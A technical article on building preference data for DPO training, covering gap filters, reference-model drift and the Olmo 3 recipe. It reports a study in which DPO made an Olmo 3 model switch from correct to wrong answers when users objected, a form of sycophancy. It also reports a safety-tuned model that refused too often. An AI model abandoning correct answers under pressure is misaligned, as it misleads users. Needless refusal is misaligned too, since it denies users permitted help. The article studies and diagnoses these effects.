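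Suppose $s$ is 1 for poems, which a model writes with very uneven quality, and 0.3 for simple factual questions, which it answers almost the same way every time. Then sixteen answers to a factual question have about the same expected gap as two poems.

A minimum-gap rule therefore removes some kinds of prompts much more often than others. Suppose that half of the prompts ask for poems and half ask for facts, and that the developer keeps a prompt only if its best and worst responses differ by at least 1:

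| Responses per prompt | Poem prompts kept | Factual prompts kept | Factual share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 13% | 12% |
| 16 | 100% | 58% | 37% |

With two responses per prompt, almost no factual questions remain. Sixteen responses restore much of the coverage but require eight times as much generation, and many of the extra pairs result from judge errors. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the factual answers it rates best and worst out of 16 will seem to differ by 2.1 on average, but their true gap will be only about 0.5.

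It doesn't matter much if the rule removes questions that the model always answers well. But it also removes questions on which the model always makes the same mistake. If a program checks the answers and the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect solution is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time and 15% for one it solves 2% of the time. Most of the hardest problems therefore produce no pair, and keeping them would require a correct solution from another model.

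Some rules also set a minimum quality for the chosen response. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model writes five reports for each prompt, and the best and worst form a pair only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. Five reports scoring 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 produce no pair, even though the best is better than the worst. The minimum avoids teaching the model to prefer one poor report to another, but it removes the prompts that the model handles worst.

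### What happens over repeated rounds?

Repeated rounds of sampling and training can make a model's answers less varied. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this for IPO, the loss with a fixed target margin, and reaches similar conclusions for DPO. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the probability of sampling response $j$. The best policy for a prompt is then

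$$\pi(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{\,\eta\, w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the average chance that response $i$ beats a sampled response, and $\eta$ is the strength of the update. (The paper calls this strength beta, but a larger value moves the policy further from the reference model, the opposite of beta in DPO.)

A better sampler makes the policy more selective among good responses, because comparisons with bad ones hardly separate them. The paper proves this for preferences that follow a consistent ranking and meet some further conditions. For example, suppose that responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −5. If 80% of the samples are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, then A and B both win most of their comparisons, and their average win rates differ by only 0.05. With an $\eta$ of 10, the update multiplies the ratio of A's probability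 to B's by 1.6. If only 10% of the samples are C, the win rates differ by 0.21 and the ratio is multiplied by 8.

The choice of reference model determines whether this effect builds up over rounds. Suppose there are only two responses, which start out equally probable, and annotators prefer A to B 52% of the time. Let $L_t$ be the log of A's probability divided by B's after $t$ rounds. If the reference model's log-probabilities are a weighted average of the current policy's, with weight $\alpha$, and the original reference model's, then

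$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + 0.02\,\eta$$

If $\eta$ is 10 and the reference model never changes, A's probability is 55% after every round. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the probability approaches 88%. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the probability reaches 98% after 20 rounds and keeps rising, even though annotators barely prefer A. Kim and colleagues' version of on-policy DPO avoids this by keeping the original reference model.

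*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also attributes the concentration to a larger share of on-policy samples, but the evidence for this is weaker. If $\lambda$ is that share, the proven lower bound on concentration depends on $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is highest at one half and falls to zero when all samples are on-policy. In the two-response example, the share makes no difference. The experiments vary the on-policy share only together with the update strength, so they don't isolate the share's effect.

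The on-policy share clearly matters when preferences form a cycle, for instance when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then raises whichever response beats the currently common one, so the policy may never settle. If each response in the cycle wins with probability $0.5 + a$, the balanced policy is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

The policy starts to oscillate once $\eta$ exceeds 8.7 if the reference model is fixed, all samples are on-policy and the win rate is 70%. This limit doubles to 17.3 if half of the samples come from a fixed source.

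The experiments simulate these updates without training a language model. They use prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each. For every pair of responses, the researchers picked a random quality, such as helpfulness, and converted the difference in their scores on it into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic examples and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Updating the reference model more or making the updates stronger led to larger oscillations in the cyclic examples and less varied policies in the others. The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds, whereas published recipes usually have a handful, so policies may lose much less variety in practice.

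### From Llama 3 to Tülu 3

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes an early large-scale compromise. Meta trained in several rounds and used DPO mainly on the latest human comparisons, which it had collected with the best models from earlier rounds. This kept the responses close to the current policy, but each round required new human labels. Meta also dropped pairs whose responses annotators considered similar, which widened the average gap between chosen and rejected responses.

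Tülu 3, also from 2024, replaced the human labels with a judge model and used responses from both the policy and other models. Lambert, who worked on it, says including some of the policy's own responses helped. He thinks these responses direct DPO towards the tokens the policy is likely to write. The other models' responses provide contrast that two samples from the policy might lack.

### Olmo 3 gives up on-policy responses for a larger gap

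*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented recipes, used for the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models of the same name, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. In every preference pair used to train the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, following the delta learning approach of Geng and colleagues. Building pairs by judging responses from many models wasn't practical, because few open models revealed their reasoning.

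A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO raised scores for competition mathematics and programming by about 5 to 8 points but lowered the score for following explicit instructions from 79.7 to 75.2. Running DPO before reinforcement learning also helped. In single runs, the final average was 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it.

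The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, also uses judged pairs. More than 20 models supplied responses, and GPT-4.1 scored four responses to each prompt. At first, Ettinger and colleagues updated the recipe from their previous model, OLMo 2, with a better judge and newer generators. The new data gave no better results on average than the old data. The researchers suspected that nearly all the new generators were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed.

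They therefore made sure that two of the four responses came from a group of seven weaker models. Random selection would have included at least two of these for only about a third of the prompts. They also began using the worst of the four as the rejected response. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model, along with its scores for chat (AlpacaEval 2) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

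| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 12.7 |
| New judge and generators | 55.4 | 47.5 | 14.7 |
| Same, with weaker models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 18.2 |
| Same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 22.0 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 21.1 |

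The first new dataset raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points over the old data, but the weaker models helped on other tasks. Using the worst response as the rejected one added 1.1 points to the average without changing the chosen responses, which is the clearest sign here that the gap itself matters. Combining both kinds of pairs beat the Qwen pairs alone by 2.8 points, but most of that lead comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Without that benchmark, the lead is 1.0 point.

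Larger gaps also brought longer answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the Qwen pairs had a similar bias. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores in mathematics, where long answers help, but the developers nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. The length-limited model also ended up better after reinforcement learning, and they suspect this was because it made better use of that stage's limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. Like a minimum gap, a length limit can remove whole kinds of requests, in this case those where a good answer must be much longer than a poor one.

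### How Olmo 3 chose its prompts

For the chat model, Ettinger and colleagues started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts from their pool. They then removed one subject at a time, or filled half of the sample with a single subject. Without the mathematics prompts, DPO still raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 56.2 to 67.2, compared with 67.3 for the original sample, though the science prompts may have contained some calculations.

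Removing the code prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score from 45.4 to 40.6, while adding more of them made the model worse at programming. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that a prompt's subject doesn't reliably predict how its two responses will differ, or what the model will learn from that difference. An uneven mix of subjects may therefore matter less than it appears from the task shares in Djuhera and colleagues' audit.

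They compared nine hand-made mixtures with the uniform sample and used the one that scored best. Hand-made mixtures did better than the uniform one, but choosing the best of nine exaggerates the chosen mixture's lead. If all nine were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would still be about 0.7 points above their average.

One recipe included 10,000 multi-turn pairs to improve longer conversations. For half of them, a model extended an existing prompt with follow-up requests. The other half used related questions or paraphrases as the earlier turns. The two responses in each pair differed only in the last turn, so it was clear which turn the label referred to.

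The best amount of data depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 of the Qwen pairs, while scores in competition mathematics were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tried several dataset sizes as well as learning rates. Their final chat data contained about 260,000 pairs. They divided each log-ratio by the response's length and set beta to 5, which for a 500-token response corresponds to a beta of 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

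### A side effect of the Olmo 3 pairs

The recipe also made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

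The Qwen pairs caused most of the increase. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the rate reached 35%, and when they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate much less than DPO did, which suggests the model learned from the difference between the two generators.

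This fits Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the policy favours a response according to how much more probable it is under the first model than under the second. DPO can therefore strengthen anything that the larger model does more often. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different generators and found that the log of the ratio between the generators' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models are usually both more capable and more likely to give in, so this correlation alone can't show whether the difference in capability or the difference in giving in matters.

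A developer would have struggled to find the problem in the data. Only 4% of the examples had several turns, and only 11 in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact. The model did not wrongly back down in any of those 11. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had reduced other unwanted behaviours, but this had little effect on this one.

They repeated the test with Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model. Tülu 3's original pairs slightly lowered the rate of giving in, but the rate more than doubled when Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote new responses to the same prompts. The starting model was also the same, so the new responses and the way of labelling them must have caused the change.

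### Other recent recipes

According to Lambert, SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, also used DPO on reasoning after SFT. Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, used semi-online data and finished with reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO suits recipes in which a model learns from many different teachers, as Olmo 3 does, but that labs with enough engineers can get better results with other methods.

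*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a large gap from a single model, Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. To teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, the researchers first used a human-written refusal as the chosen response and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. The model then refused too often and lost other abilities. They had more success when they used a system prompt (a hidden instruction before the user's request) to make the model write the refusal itself.

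They attribute the difference to how improbable the human refusals were under the SFT model, but they give no measurements for the comparison. The successful pairs came close to the ideal of two clearly different responses that the policy might plausibly write. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, by contrast, both of the model's responses were usually refusals. A suitable instruction can therefore create a contrast that random sampling would rarely produce. But the model generated its refusal with that instruction in its context, and the refusal may be less probable without it.

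For writing tasks, Li and colleagues sampled several responses and scored them with a reward model. For instructions with explicit constraints, people constructed and labelled the pairs. Using a different method for each kind of request avoids applying a single minimum gap to all of them.

On-policy data remains common for specialised tasks. *From SFT to RL* (2026), about models that find security flaws in programs, samples eight responses per question from the SFT model and has a judge sort them into preferred and rejected ones. The stated aim is to limit the mismatch between the data and the policy. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate preference datasets for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Separate datasets make sense if the most useful pairs depend on what a model can already do, as Gao and colleagues found, but they keep developers from reusing one dataset for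 several models.

Developers can also adjust the balance after training. *EngGPT2* (2026) follows SmolLM3 in merging models, or averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Its developers combined the SFT model with two to six checkpoints from preference training and tried different proportions. A larger share of the SFT model should undo some of the unwanted changes from preference training, but also some of the improvement.

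### Checks before training

A developer can measure distribution match by computing the reference model's average log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected responses, and comparing it with the average for the model's own samples. Totals would mainly reflect length. A moderate difference from the model's own samples is no reason to discard a pair, since somewhat improbable failures worked better than probable ones in Cai and colleagues' programming experiments. The average can also hide a few extremely improbable tokens, so the lowest values are worth checking too, especially in rejected responses, where such tokens can cause squeezing.

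Filters need a similar check, in which the developer sorts prompts by kind and counts them before and after each step. This would reveal, for example, that a minimum gap removes nearly all factual questions. The developer can then examine a sample of the removed prompts to see whether the model answers them consistently well or consistently badly.

A classifier that predicts which response is preferred from length and formatting can reveal shortcuts, especially if the developer tests it separately on each kind of request. The simplest such classifier always picks the longer response. But this kind of classifier would not have revealed the tendency to give in that Olmo 3 picked up. If only two models write the responses, the developer can also test how those models behave. If a behaviour is 20 times as common in one model as in the other, DPO may pass it on.

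### Checks during and after training

Training code for DPO already computes the log-probability of the chosen response, so recording it separately from the margin takes almost no extra computation. Interpreting a drop in this log-probability requires knowing the length of the response. A drop of 12 units makes each token on average only about 3% less probable in a 400-token answer, but about 70% less probable in a ten-token refusal.

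A fall in this value is a reason to sample new answers from the model and check which kinds have become more probable. Repetitive or unsafe answers are a reason to stop training, but the fall can also be harmless, so stopping automatically at a set limit could end a good run. The developer should also track the probability of ordinary good answers that are not in the training pairs, since it can fall even further.

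Results on new prompts need to be reported separately for each kind of request. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model's AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7 and its MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6, but lowered its safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. The tests should include behaviours missing from the training prompts, such as how the model responds when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. Each kind of request also needs enough test examples, because a small set can reveal only large failures.
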